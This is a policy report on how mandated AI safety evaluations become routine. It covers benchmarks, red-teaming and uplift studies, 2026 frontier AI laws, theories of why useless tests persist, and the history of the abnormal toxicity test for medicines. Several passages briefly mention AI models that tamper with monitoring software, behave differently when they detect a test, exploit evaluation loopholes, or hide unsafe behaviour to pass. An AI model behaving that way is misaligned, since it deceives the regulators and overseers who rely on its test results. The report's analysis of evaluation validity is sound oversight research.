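# How mandated AI safety evaluations become routine, and whether they are re-examined

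## What AI developers must test, and what it means for a test to become routine

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to judge how dangerous it is. A developer might measure how well a chatbot can explain how to culture a pathogen, or check whether a coding agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) tampers with the software that monitors it. Companies began running such tests voluntarily. Since 2023, a handful of governments have turned parts of the practice into mandates, which are legal duties to conduct or report a test or assessment. Most of the newer mandates apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually identify these companies by the computing power used in training, and sometimes also by revenue.

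Governments required tests of medicines, banks and couples about to marry well before they required tests of AI, and some of those older tests stayed in force long after the evidence for them had weakened. The same could happen to AI evaluations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

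### How people evaluate a model

The cheapest evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. The tester gives each item to the model, a program or a second model grades the replies, and the result is a percentage score. Because everyone uses the same items, scores can be compared across models and over time. But because the items are fixed, they leak into training data, and eventually every new model scores near the top. A virology quiz also tests only what a model knows, which is different from what a malicious person could do with the model.

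Red-teaming has no fixed set of test questions. Testers play the attacker and try to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, for instance by rephrasing a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts, or hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. A successful attack is hard to dispute, but a failed one may only mean that the testers lacked skill or time.

Neither method directly shows whether a model would make a dangerous person more dangerous. To test that, researchers run a trial, often called an uplift study, of how much the model helps novices. They recruit people without relevant training and randomly assign them to work with either the model or ordinary internet search alone. Both groups attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and the researchers compare how many in each group finish. This method comes closest to measuring the harm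 that legislators have in mind. But it is slow and expensive, a small trial can miss a real effect, and the developer may have released a newer model by the time the results are in.

An outside audit is a check by someone other than the developer. The auditor may rerun the benchmarks and attack the model, or may only read documents and interview staff. Both are usually called audits, so a model can be described as independently audited even if no outsider has tested it.

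### What the law requires in December 2026

Legal duties to evaluate differ in how much choice they leave the developer. A pass duty requires a company to reach a set threshold on a prescribed test. A testing duty requires the company to evaluate its system but lets it choose the tests. A disclosure duty requires it to publish or submit an account of what it did. Most laws combine these duties, so the last column of the table gives each law's main one.

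| Law | Start | What the developer must do | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Testing |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow its own safety framework; summarise risk assessments and results at each release | Disclosure |
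| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California, with faster incident reports | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Nearly the same as California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Disclosure |
| China, generative AI rules | August 2023 | Complete a security assessment before offering certain public services, with pass marks in a technical standard | Pass |
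| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | For very large models, identify, assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the science ministry | Testing |

The European duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the market. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires their providers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, the European term for red-teaming. The article names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard appears, and a provider that follows neither must satisfy the Commission that its alternative is adequate. A future standard could therefore reduce developers' freedom to choose their tests, and one that listed particular tests and scores would move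 Europe some way towards a pass duty. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the start of enforcement a year later.

California passed a lighter law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, a state working group drew up principles for a replacement. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the resulting law, SB 53, as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical,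 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control.

The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies the main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which they would regard a capability as dangerous and their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must summarise the risk assessments they made under that framework, the results, and how far third parties took part. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish only seven descriptive items, such as the release date, supported languages and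 intended uses, none of which is a test result.

The legislature did not prescribe any evaluation, but it did require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. This gives the disclosure duty some force, because a company that promises an uplift study in its framework breaks the law if it skips the study. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. However, a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and a bad result blocks a release only if the framework provides for that.

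New York and Illinois copied most of this design. New York's bill has the same ten framework topics and the same release summaries, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed this amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also weakened the original act by cutting the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and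 colleagues, 2026).

Policy groups disagree about whether disclosure is enough. In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations call instead for binding government standards and mandatory audits. They argue that companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and should not write their own rules. Bailey's point matters for routinisation because a test written into statute is harder to replace when it stops working. The letter points to a different danger, which is that a company that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones.

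The US federal government has imposed no comparable duty. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets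 First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the underlying accord as nonbinding. In Britain the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, and no statute appears to oblige them to take part.

### Running a test and knowing that it works

Suppose a law requires every developer to give its model fifty hacking exercises before release, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than twenty-five. Officials wrote the test rules when models could do little more than answer questions, and the rules allow one attempt per exercise and no software tools. A developer runs the test correctly, its model solves ten exercises, and the developer reports this honestly. An inspector checks the logs and finds everything in order. Then a researcher gives the same model ordinary hacking tools and an afternoon to work, and it solves forty.

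The inspector asked whether the developer had run the test, and an inquiry limited to that question is a compliance audit. The researcher asked about the test's validity, the degree to which it measures the risk it is supposed to measure. Further clean inspections could not have exposed the problem in this example, because the fault lay in the rules that the inspector was applying. Conversely, a developer that replaced the official exercises with a harder and more realistic set would know more about its model but would be in breach of the rules.

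Real mandates contain the same gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor, who must report whether the company "has substantially complied" with the framework and disclosure requirements. The auditor could do this without judging whether the company's evaluations detect danger. Validity is an especially pressing question for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

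### Signs that a test has become routine

Routinisation happens when people keep running a required test but stop asking whether it works. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, but they can look for traces of it in the documents.

One sign that a test has become routine is that reports on successive models use a fixed template, with the same headings and sentences and only the figures changed. This alone proves little, because templates make reports comparable, and Illinois requires machine-readable summaries so that others can verify companies' claims about their models. A template becomes suspicious when it stays the same after the technology changes in a way that should have changed the questions, for example if developers still reported results on the fifty exercises after their models could use tools.

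If nearly every system passes, the test may be too easy, or developers may be finding and fixing faults beforehand because they know the test is coming. The pass rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out requires examining what happened before the official attempt, or testing a system with a known fault to see whether that system fails.

A record of a delayed release, an added safeguard or an abandoned product shows that somebody acted on an evaluation. If years of testing have produced no such record, the test may have become a formality. This has not happened with frontier AI so far. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A decision that is missing from a published report may still have happened,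 because the three American state laws let companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material.

The sign closest to the definition is that nobody has re-examined the test's validity. Re-examination means investigating whether the test achieves its purpose, with a real possibility that the answer will change or end the test. A yearly update of names and dates does not qualify. This sign probably deserves the most weight when the others conflict. A test that everybody passes may still be worth keeping if somebody has recently confirmed that it would catch a dangerous system, and a mix of passes and failures could come from a test that measures nothing important.

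Frontier AI laws are too new to be judged by these signs. As of early December 2026, the European duty has applied for sixteen months and been enforceable for four. California's is eleven months old, New York's has not begun, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Even China's rules go back only to 2023. No one can yet show that one of these mandates has stayed in force after the evidence stopped supporting it, or that a review has fixed one. Older tests in medicine and finance have run long enough to show both, so for now expectations about AI have to rest largely on inference from them. But AI evaluations may lose their validity faster than those cases suggest, because AI models, unlike medicines, can behave differently when they detect a test, and they become markedly more capable every few months.

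## Why required tests persist: the main explanations

The fifty hacking exercises in the earlier example could stay in the rules for years after a researcher had shown that they miss dangerous models. By then a standards committee, a reporting form, a testing industry and much legal advice would depend on the exercises, and each would make them harder to replace.

### From a phrase in a statute to a defence in court

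A legislature might require only that developers test for dangerous hacking ability. Wording that vague stays usable because testers can change their methods without a new law. Repealing the requirement is harder, since it takes a majority and sometimes another government's consent. New Hampshire's legislature voted in 2025 to end yearly vehicle inspections from 31 January 2026, but the inspections were part of the state's plan for meeting the federal Clean Air Act. A federal judge found that ending them before the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the change would violate the Act, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge Puts Brakes on New Hampshire Plan to Abolish Car Inspections* (2026). The agency had last reviewed and approved the programme in 2013.

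Developers need to know what counts as testing, so a committee writes a technical standard that turns "test for hacking ability" into a specific set of fifty exercises. To change the exercises, the committee must meet again and agree, and some of its members may work for companies whose models pass the current version. A standard can also shift the burden of proof. The EU requires providers to justify any alternative to the code or standard, so a developer with a better test has to do extra work before relying on it.

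Next, regulators turn the standard into a form. The EU AI Act, for example, calls for a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Companies write software to fill in the form, and officials build a database to hold the answers. After a few years the officials have a series of comparable figures, and a new test would interrupt it. The form also narrows what people report, because it has no box for dangers that nobody foresaw.

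By this point some people earn their living from the test. Gordon-Darby owns the vendor that had run New Hampshire's inspections since they began, and it sued to stop the repeal, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The company expected to lose at least $4.1 million in fees in 2026, according to NH Journal's *Judge Throws Wrench in Inspection Repeal*. It won an injunction, but the state stopped the inspections anyway, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. Gordon-Darby withdrew the suit on 7 May, after an appeals court paused the injunction. In its notice, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database, the company said that the appeals court's procedural concerns could now be "easily remedied". The suit doesn't show whether the inspections were useful, because the dispute was about federal approval and the company had millions of dollars at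 stake whether or not the inspections made anyone safer.

AI testing already has suppliers with a similar interest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends specifications for expert red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and the paper discloses that the recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. This conflict doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind. But specialists usually know the most about a test, so a government reviewing one will often have to consult people who would lose work if it ended.

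The companies being tested have also invested in the existing tests. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, cites one commenter who expected mandatory evaluation to require technical, legal and social expertise, data, and computing power. A business lobby put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies may resist these costs at first. But once they have hired the staff and built the systems for one test, switching to another means paying again, while keeping the existing test means that rivals entering the market later must pay its full cost.

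The last stage comes after an accident, when the developer's lawyers produce the test report as evidence of reasonable care. Removing the test from the rules would then take that defence away from every company that relied on it. A regulator that calls the test worthless also invites questions about the products it let through. Penalising harm separately is one way to weaken this protection. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, explores a scheme in which one mechanism confirms that companies carry out regular evaluations and another penalises them when harm occurs. A company facing that penalty would still want to know whether its tests worked.

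### What keeps a test in place

Organisations keep procedures for reasons other than results. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt the structures their society regards as proper because doing so brings them legitimacy, money and protection from blame. One of their examples is the economic forecast that a company commissions even though "no one may read, understand, or believe" it. The forecast reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they decided prudently. Close inspection would threaten these benefits by exposing the gap between the procedure and its results, so Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum and accrediting bodies and government agencies to go along with this. Their paper is theoretical; it suggests ways to test its claims but offers little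 data of its own.

That theory seems to predict less checking as procedures spread, but checking increased greatly over the following decades. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argued that these demands are poorly matched to what audits can deliver. To satisfy an auditor, an organisation has to make its work auditable by setting up internal controls and formal performance records. The auditor can then examine the controls, which is much easier than judging the work. On this account, more auditing can make routinisation worse, because each clean audit adds to public confidence in a procedure whose value nobody has checked.

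Neither account requires anyone to cheat, but both can be read cynically, as describing an organisation that says one thing and does another. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, thought scholars had paid too much attention to that kind of hypocrisy. They describe a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation faithfully does what its policy says but the policy does little to achieve its goal. The developer that honestly ran the fifty exercises is an example. Bromley and Powell expect this gap where people cannot easily see how an activity affects the outcome, and they name three consequences: more complicated internal structures, constant reform, and resources diverted from the main goal. Constant reform can be mistaken for re-examination when a test's rules change every year but the revisions concern only forms and procedures.

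American employment cases suggest that judges often don't ask whether a procedure works, though doing so could break the pattern. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers set up grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal-opportunity offices, many of which did little to reduce discrimination. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that courts came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most readily when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intentions.

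Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then tested whether this affected who won. They analysed 989 opinions and separated employer structures, such as policies, that judges had examined from those accepted without scrutiny. In district courts, the share of opinions with at least one unexamined structure rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. Each unexamined structure was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The fall was about 70% for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate, so employers did nearly as well with a policy the judge had not checked as with one that passed. The study cannot prove that deference decided the cases, since a judge might choose the outcome first and cite the policy afterwards. But the pattern held in comparisons of opinions by the same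 judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

Workplace safety researchers have reached a similar view from inside companies. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities done in the name of safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that because prevention is very hard to measure, evidence of the activity takes the place of evidence of the result. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their own tasks. If that is common, many people who run required tests could not tell a reviewer what the tests are for, because they have never had to know.

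Blame gives officials a more personal reason to keep a test. Suppose a test costs developers $20 million a year and has no effect on the chance of a serious accident, which is 5% during an official's time in office. If the official keeps the test and an accident happens, the official can say that the agency required testing. If the official drops it and the same accident happens, a parliamentary committee will ask why. Dropping the test saves society $20 million a year, but its main effect on the official is a 5% chance of being blamed for an accident.

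The evidence for unequal blame is thinner than the evidence for judicial deference and comes mostly from accounts of how safety tasks pile up. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from myosh, a company that sells safety-management software, describes a study of "safety clutter" (safety activities that do not make operational work safer). It reports that the organisations studied required no evidence before adding a task, which made tasks easier to add than to remove. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* reports that construction companies worry that their safety systems have become bloated but are reluctant to cut them back. Power made the political version of the point in a 1990s article for The Independent, complaining that anyone who questioned the validity of audits was "automatically cast as a defender of secretive privileges".

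Politicians do sometimes drop a safety test, as New Hampshire did when it repealed its yearly car inspection. Drivers there paid for the inspection every year, and the whole legislature shared responsibility for the repeal, which probably made the decision easier than it would be for a single official. Few voters will notice the cost of an AI evaluation. The companies that pay for it can lobby for repeal, but they may also come to value the legal protection it gives them.

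The explanations overlap, so the survival of a useless test does not show which one is right. They differ more in what we would expect to end such a test. The table applies each theory to that question, and most of its entries are inferences.

| Explanation | Where a useless test should last longest | What should dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Where outsiders cannot judge the product for themselves | Inquiry by a body that gains nothing from the test's reputation |
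| Auditability (Power) | Where the procedure leaves tidy records | Direct questioning of the people who do the work |
| Means cut off from ends (Bromley and Powell) | Where nobody can trace the test's effect on harm | Data linking test results to later harm |
| Judicial deference (Edelman and colleagues) | Where liability depends on something judges cannot observe | Courts that ask whether the test works |
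| Safety work (Rae and Provan) | Where serious accidents are too rare to count | Another way to reassure customers and regulators |
| Unequal blame | Where an accident would be conspicuous and the savings would not | Shared responsibility for the decision, or a replacement test |

Frontier AI meets most of the conditions in the middle column. The public cannot judge how dangerous a model is, the catastrophes that the laws address are rare or have never happened, and nobody can yet trace a given evaluation's effect on them. On these theories, an AI evaluation that stopped working would be unusually likely to persist. On the other hand, the field has many outside researchers who like to publish failures, including those of tests.

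### Why one failure in a thousand proves little

These theories explain why a test stays, but not why it stops working. One common reason is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, and in everyday use the law says that a measure loses its value when people start aiming for it. A score on fifty hacking exercises may track hacking ability quite well while nobody cares about it. Once a high score means that a developer must add safeguards, the developer has a reason to make the model do badly on those exercises, and can do so without making it any worse at other hacking. Officials then see fewer failures each year and may conclude that the rule is a success.

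They might be right, since a successful rule would also produce a low failure rate. Suppose that regulators test 1,000 systems a year for a serious fault and block any that fail. The test raises no false alarms, and one system fails. One possibility is that the test deters faults. Without it, 50 systems would have had the fault, but developers know the test is coming and fix 49 of them beforehand. Another is that the fault is rare, and only one system would have had it even without the test. A third is that 50 systems have the fault and the test misses 49 of them.

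| Per 1,000 systems | The test deters faults | Faults are rare | The test misses faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty if there were no test | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Faulty when tested | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty but released, with the test in place | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Faulty and released, if the test ended | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The official figure is 1 in 1,000 in all three cases, but each calls for a different decision. Where the test deters faults, ending it would let 50 faulty systems a year into use, so the regulator should keep it. Where faults are rare, the test stops one faulty system for every thousand it examines, and whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm that system would cause. Where the test misses faults, it also stops only one, but the regulator needs a better test because 49 faulty systems are already in use. A real test may well combine all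 three, and false alarms would make the figure even harder to interpret.

Waiting for accidents may not show whether a test works. If each faulty system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the 49 that slipped through would together cause about one disaster every 200 years. A regulator could watch them for a whole career without seeing one. Planting faults on purpose is a quicker check, since a test that works should catch them.

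The figures for frontier AI are even less informative, because companies release few frontier models. If thirty models in a row passed a test, and their results were independent, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also argues that a safety claim is about what a system will not do, even under pressure, and that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. An advanced model may also pass an evaluation by hiding unsafe behaviour. Navaie therefore thinks that the 0.1% of cases a model fails deserve more attention than the 99.9% it passes. This is sound advice when there are failures to study, but it helps little when a model passes every test.

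### The case for routine

Routine has benefits. A developer that runs the same test in the same way on each model can tell whether the new one is more dangerous than the last. Predictable tests let companies plan, and make it harder for a regulator to treat one company more harshly than another. Routine also makes tests harder to skip. A manager facing a launch deadline can easily find a reason why a particular model doesn't need the full evaluation, and with a fixed rule the testing team doesn't have to win that argument every time.

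The critics of routine mostly accept this. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremonial structures harm society overall, and suggested that such structures may even work best in the long run because they bind people to act in good faith. Rae and Provan argue that a company that did no visible safety work could not convince others it was doing enough, and so could not operate. Power wrote in his newspaper article that audits, often very demanding ones, are needed because business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight.

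Surgery offers some unusually direct evidence on the separate question of whether a routine improves results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covers patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after surgical teams adopted a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers a whole province where hospitals adopted checklists and had to report publicly on their use. It compares more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital's adoption. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications barely changed,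 from 3.86% to 3.82%.

Neither study randomised hospitals, so other changes may have affected both results. The Ontario hospitals also started with fewer deaths, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for staff to learn a new habit. Volunteers in the first study may also have used the checklist to talk to one another, while some Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes because they had to. The two studies can't establish whether this happened, but they show that a good result from willing early adopters is weak evidence for what a mandate will achieve.

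What happens after adoption probably depends on whether anyone is accountable for the outcome. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) points out that *Working Law* (2016), Edelman's book on civil rights compliance, left open when largely symbolic structures might be effective. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research that partly answers this. Employers that had accepted concrete targets and timetables, and would be held to them, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

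Comparability is the hardest of these benefits to keep when a test changes, because a new test breaks the series of results that made the old one useful. A regulator can run both tests on the same systems for a while to learn how old scores translate into new ones. In frontier AI that overlap would have to be short, since a test that took two years to phase in might be out of date before it had replaced the old one.

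## The abnormal toxicity test for medicines

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers of vaccines and antisera had to inject a sample of each batch into a few mice and guinea pigs and see whether the animals fell ill. Europeans call this the abnormal toxicity test, Americans the general safety test, and the World Health Organization (WHO) the innocuity test. Regulators eventually reviewed thousands of results to find out which problems it had detected, which makes it an unusually well-documented example of a test that was still required after it had stopped being useful.

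### From phenol to everything

Around 1900, doctors treated diphtheria with antiserum, a product made from the blood of immunised animals. Manufacturers preserved it with phenol, which is poisonous in large amounts, and chemists had no good way to measure the phenol in a finished serum. Mice are sensitive to phenol, so a sick mouse was a sign of too much. Testers used guinea pigs in the same way to detect tetanus toxin, according to EFPIA's *Rationale for Removing Abnormal Toxicity Testing* (2015), a position paper from the European drug industry's trade association. In both cases they knew which poison they were looking for.

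Regulators later turned this test for phenol and tetanus toxin into a general check for any contaminant that might make an animal ill. US documents cite the test as early as 1909, and it entered the first Code of Federal Regulations in 1938, according to the Food and Drug Administration's 2014 proposal to repeal it, *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements*. WHO recommended the test for vaccines, blood products and some antibiotics, and India applied it to hormones and enzymes as well. The method stayed much the same, and EFPIA dates its last significant change to around 1940.

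The 2012 British Pharmacopoeia, an official book of quality standards for medicines, gives the procedure for vaccines. The tester injects one human dose, up to one millilitre, into the abdomen of each of five healthy mice and watches them for seven days. The batch passes if all five stay well and fails if more than one dies. If a single mouse dies or falls ill, the tester repeats the test on a second group and passes the batch if they all stay well. The tester must also inject two guinea pigs. The American version also required the animals to weigh at least as much at the end as at the start.

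Five mice are too few to reveal anything but a strong poison. Suppose a contaminant kills one mouse in ten and leaves the rest healthy. All five mice will survive 59% of the time. Exactly one will die 33% of the time, and the whole second group will then survive in 59% of those cases. Overall, the contaminated batch would pass the test 78% of the time.

The size of the dose partly makes up for this. EFPIA calculates that a 20-gram mouse given a full human dose receives 3,000 times as much per kilogram of body weight as a 60-kilogram person, and a guinea pig at least 150 times as much. Doses that large make a weak poison easier to notice, but they do the same for the effects of ingredients that are harmless to people.

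### What the old results showed

The re-examination began at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, which was running the test itself on batches that manufacturers had already tested. In 1994 it sent a detailed questionnaire to every company with a vaccine licensed in Germany. The companies that replied made most of the vaccines produced in Europe and North America, according to *Elimination of abnormal toxicity test for sera and certain vaccines* (Schwanig, Nagel and colleagues, 1997). The German research ministry funded the project, which examined whether the test still had a purpose now that manufacturers followed modern quality rules.

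*Is the abnormal toxicity test still relevant for the safety of vaccines* (Krämer, Nagel and colleagues, 1996) reported that every batch had eventually passed, so neither a manufacturer nor the authorities had ever held one back because of the test. Animals had sometimes fallen ill, but never because the batch was bad. The institute and the manufacturers also got significantly different rates of abnormal results from identical batches. The analysis covered 5,896 tests on 30,193 mice and 12,420 guinea pigs, according to a summary in *Analysis of historical data to accelerate deletion of Abnormal Toxicity Test requirement* (Kumar, Deeba and colleagues, 2024).

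A record without failures could mean that the products were clean. But Krämer and colleagues also found that the test had not identified vaccines that later caused adverse reactions, which suggests that it was missing problems. This isn't conclusive, since a vaccine can cause a reaction without being contaminated. The disagreement over identical batches is stronger evidence against the test, because if two laboratories get different answers from the same batch, at least part of the result must come from the animals or the laboratory.

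Later figures from other countries are similar. Kumar and colleagues at India's national control laboratory reviewed its tests on 4,813 batches from April 2013 to March 2023. About nine in ten were blood products. The laboratory used 33,637 animals and failed no batch. It had to repeat the test on 30 batches, each time because one guinea pig had died, and all 30 passed the second time. With no failures in 4,813 batches, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 1,600.

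Japan's infectious disease institute found no failures in 20 years of results for roughly 400 batches of blood products a year. Kumar and colleagues report that no biological product had failed in Russia since 2012, but that cephalosporin antibiotics had often failed there over a five-year period. Those failures would be a reason to keep the test if chemists had then found something wrong with the antibiotics. Otherwise, the animals may have been reacting to a very large dose of the drug.

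Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut judged official batch testing of influenza vaccines indispensable, even while it was working to abolish the animal test. Its *Ten-year study proves* describes a review of the vaccines in which official testing found quality defects in 13 of 5,800 batches, or about one in 450. The two reviews reached opposite conclusions because the influenza vaccine tests had found real defects.

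### Better controls and costly false alarms

When regulators first required the test, many manufacturers had poor control over what went into a batch, and testing on animals was a reasonable last check. The US added good manufacturing practice to its drug regulations in 1963. Under such rules, a company has to show that its process reliably makes the same product, monitor each stage, and confirm that each batch was made in the same way. Specific laboratory tests, including those for living microbes and for endotoxins (poisonous fragments of bacteria), also replaced much of what the animal test was meant to do. A manufacturer can identify the problem from a positive endotoxin test, but a guinea pig's death could have many causes.

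EFPIA's members paid for the tests, so they had an obvious interest in this argument. But the German regulator had made the same argument nearly twenty years earlier, and WHO's expert committee later agreed that modern controls protect patients better than the animal test does.

False alarms gave companies another reason to want the test dropped. EFPIA describes a protein drug that failed because of benzyl alcohol, one of its normal ingredients. In another case, one country's rules required testers to inject an oral children's vaccine into the animals' veins, and the animals reacted to the sugar in it. A false alarm can delay a batch while patients wait for it, and a company that sells worldwide may face that risk again in each country that requires the test. EFPIA said that batches already released in Europe or the US had to go through the test again in China and Russia.

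*False positive findings associated with adenoviral vector-based vaccine underscore the regulatory necessity* (2024) describes an attempt to adapt the test to a vaccine that uses a modified virus to carry its active ingredient. The researchers varied the dose volume and other conditions to find a version of the test that would not produce false positives. This makes sense for a company that must pass the test to sell its vaccine, but the goal is then to pass rather than to learn whether the vaccine is safe.

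### The American repeal

The FDA began by exempting some products from the test. In 1996 it exempted certain biotechnology products, whose makers could by then control and analyse them closely. In 1998 it exempted cell therapies and proposed a procedure for makers of any other biological product to apply for an exemption. It withdrew the procedure that August after receiving what it called "significant adverse comments", but adopted it in 2003. Applicants had to submit evidence that their product did not need the test.

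The FDA repealed the general requirement after President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to review their old regulations. It proposed repeal in 2014 and published the final rule on 2 July 2015, with effect from 3 August. The FDA's *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations That Are Duplicative of Requirements* (2015) records only two comment letters, one from a trade association and one from an animal welfare organisation, both supporting repeal. The biotechnology industry group BIO welcomed the change, saying that more advanced tests had made this one unnecessary and that repeal would spare animals.

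The repeal did not by itself allow manufacturers still running the test to stop, because the test was also written into their product licences, which the FDA left unchanged. To drop the test, a company had to file a supplement to its licence. It could begin selling batches without the test 30 days after the FDA received the filing, unless the agency objected. The FDA expected to treat each request as a change with "moderate potential" to harm the product's quality, although it had just called the general requirement outmoded or unnecessary. It wanted to review requests individually because a few products, such as those that might contain leftover toxin, could still need an animal test.

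One of the two letters asked the FDA to charge companies a fee for continuing to use the test, or to give them some other incentive to stop. The agency declined, saying this was outside the scope of the rule, which allowed companies to apply but did not require them to. A company that also exported to a country that required the test would have had little reason to apply.

AI laws could have a similar effect. Under California's SB 53, a company would still have to run a test it had written into its own framework after everyone else had abandoned that test, though it could remove the test more easily than a drug manufacturer could.

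### Europe and the World Health Organization

Europe stopped requiring routine testing of every batch around 1998, about two years after Krämer and colleagues published their analysis. Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Fewer animal experiments in medicines testing* (2018) credits the institute's research with preparing the way for this change. Removing the test from the rules altogether took another two decades. The European Pharmacopoeia sets standards for each product in a separate entry, called a monograph. By 2015 its commission had deleted the test from about 80 monographs but kept a weaker requirement in some 50 others, under which manufacturers had to show that their product would pass if tested.

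Deleting those last references required documents for each one and the unanimous agreement of the pharmacopoeia commission's member countries. A partnership between the European Commission and industry pressed for deletion, and staff at two German agencies drafted the requests. In November 2017, the pharmacopoeia commission agreed to remove the test from the remaining 49 monographs, 36 of them for human vaccines, from 1 January 2019.

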